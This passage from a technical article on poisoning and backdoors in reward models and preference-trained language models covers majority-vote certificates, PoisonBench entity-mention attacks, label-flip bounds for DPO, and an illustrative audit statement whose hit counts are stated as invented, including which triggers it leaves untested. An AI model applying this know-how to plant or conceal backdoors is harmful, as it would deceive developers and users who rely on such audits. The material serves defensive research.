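A separate test used an attack from *PoisonBench* that poisons 10% of the data to make a model mention an entity such as Tesla. The vote reduced the attack's success in all 24 comparisons, in one case from 48.9% to 5.7%. The certificates can't explain this, because 10% of the data is far more than nine pairs and would almost certainly reach all 20 parts. The vote probably helped because the models rarely put the entity's name at the same point in the answer. Reward models choose between only two replies, so their votes can't split in this way. If each had learned to choose the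 planted reply 88% of the time, the majority would probably choose it at least as often.

The computation required depends on the number of models. For a task where a language model chooses software tools, Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 small add-ons to one base model, each on 100 examples. In the median test case, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples, or 0.5%. Accuracy was 67%, compared with 40% for the base model alone, so training on 100 examples can work when the base model is already capable. But answering took 150 seconds on one GPU instead of 0.3. The certificate covers only the fine-tuning data, and a backdoor in the shared base model would be present in all 500 voting models.

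*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) certifies a very small reward model. The model learns only one weight for each fixed feature from BERT, an older language model, and it trains on ratings of single responses. The certificate limits the average loss that an attacker can cause by watching the model train and choosing each poisoned example in response. Developers can use it to choose training settings. It doesn't guarantee the result of any particular comparison, and the paper leaves deep networks to future work.

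### What theory says about corrupted preferences

Other researchers limit the damage from corrupted preferences without training many models. In 2025, Nika and colleagues wrote that a strong theory of this kind was still missing. Several results have since appeared, mostly for models that are linear in fixed features.

The linear case is simple enough to show directly. Let the reward be $\theta^\top\psi(x,y)$, where $\psi$ is a fixed list of features and $\theta$ the learned weights, and let $v=\psi(x,y^+)-\psi(x,y^-)$. The gradient of the training loss for one pair is

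$$\big(\sigma(\theta^\top v)-1\big)\,v \ \text{ with the honest label}, \qquad \sigma(\theta^\top v)\,v \ \text{ with the label flipped}$$

The difference is $v$, whatever the current weights are. Before training, the developer can therefore calculate how much harm each flip could do, without knowing which labels the attacker flipped or why.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) use the same fact for DPO in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. Their method deletes the $K$ pairs with the longest $v$ and trains on the rest. They prove a limit on how far the resulting model can be from one trained on clean data, for every possible choice of up to $K$ flips. The guarantee holds only if the developer sets $K$ to at least the number of flips, but a larger $K$ discards more good data.

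In a test on 160,000 pairs from SHP with 30% of the labels flipped, deletion reduced the KL divergence from the clean policy from 0.155 to 0.018 when the attacker flipped the pairs with the longest $v$. A targeted attack was harder to counter. The divergence was 0.130 with only a penalty on large weight changes, and 0.118 with both the penalty and deletion.

The proved limit on the divergence is much weaker than these results. It is $\tfrac12(\Delta/\mu)^2$, where $\Delta$ is the largest error in the gradient and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves. With 2,000 flips among 46,000 pairs and the 384 features used in the experiments, the flips that survive deletion can contribute $2{,}000\,\delta/44{,}000$ to $\Delta$, where $\delta$ is at most 2. The curvature $\mu$ can't exceed $\delta^2/(4\times384)$. The limit is therefore at least 600, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

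Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a model that keeps learning from new comparisons. Their bound on its total loss has one term for ordinary uncertainty and another proportional to the amount of corruption. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) covers RLHF and DPO on a fixed dataset, and *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) covers several agents learning together when an attacker has corrupted a fraction of the data. These results limit overall loss, so they could hold even if a model strongly favoured one rarely mentioned brand.

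SignCert-PO, from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gives less weight to responses whose training signal would change direction if the reward model's parameters changed slightly. Despite its name, it doesn't certify a reward model against poisoning, because it doesn't connect the size of the parameter change to a number of poisoned pairs.

### An audit statement for a hypothetical reward model

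A developer who trains one large reward model in the usual way therefore has no certificate against unknown targets. The auditor can still report exactly what the tests covered. The statement below is for an imaginary reward model with 3 billion parameters. The auditor has its weights and a matched control that the developer trained on trusted data. The hit counts are invented, but the thresholds and detectable effects are calculated for tests of this size.

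| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Candidates tested | 100,000 listed names, each in a positive and a negative tone; all 128,000 one-token triggers |
| Probe format for names | 200 random user questions per candidate; a reply that mentions the name against an ordinary good reply; two language models wrote the replies |
| Probe format for triggers | 200 pairs of one harmless and one harmful reply, with the token at the end of the prompt |
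| Smallest detectable effect | With 95% probability, the audit flags any listed name that wins at least 74% of comparisons, and any token that lowers the harmless reply's win rate from 75% to 52% or less |
| False-hit rate | Less than a 4% chance of any hit through luck alone, if clean names win at most half their comparisons and clean tokens leave the 75% unchanged; the same tests flagged 66 name-and-tone combinations and 8 tokens on the control |
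| Hits | 64 name-and-tone combinations and 9 tokens; the control shared all but 3 combinations and 1 token, and these 4 matched the control on 1,000 fresh pairs each |
| Random sample | No strong reversals against the control on 30,000 prompts from the developer's chat logs, so a rate below 1 in 10,000 on such prompts, with 95% confidence |
| Not tested | Names not on the list; preferences limited to one topic; triggers of two or more tokens; triggers that are a topic or tone; triggers for anything other than harmful replies; backdoors that need a secret key |

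The tests in this example require about 91 million scores, which takes roughly four days on one GPU at 250 scores a second. If "SUDO" is a single token, they would detect the trigger even at the 0.5% poisoning rate, where it lowered the harmless reply's win rate to 44%. If the tokenizer splits "SUDO" into two tokens, the trigger falls under "not tested".

If the developer summarised the same audit as "no poisoning found", a reader couldn't tell which targets remained possible, or whether the test could have found anything at all. That summary would also be true of an audit with ten probes, or of one that tested only names when the attacker had planted a trigger.

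Auditors seem most likely to leave out the false-hit rate. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all published defences report results only on backdoored models and omit how often they wrongly flag clean ones. Without that rate, a reader can't judge a hit. The 64 name-and-tone combinations in the example would look alarming without the control, which produced 66.

The statement also applies to only one set of weights. If the developer retrains the model to remove a suspicious preference, the auditor has to run the tests again. Reese and colleagues warn that defenders can't be certain a repair has removed all of the planted behaviour.
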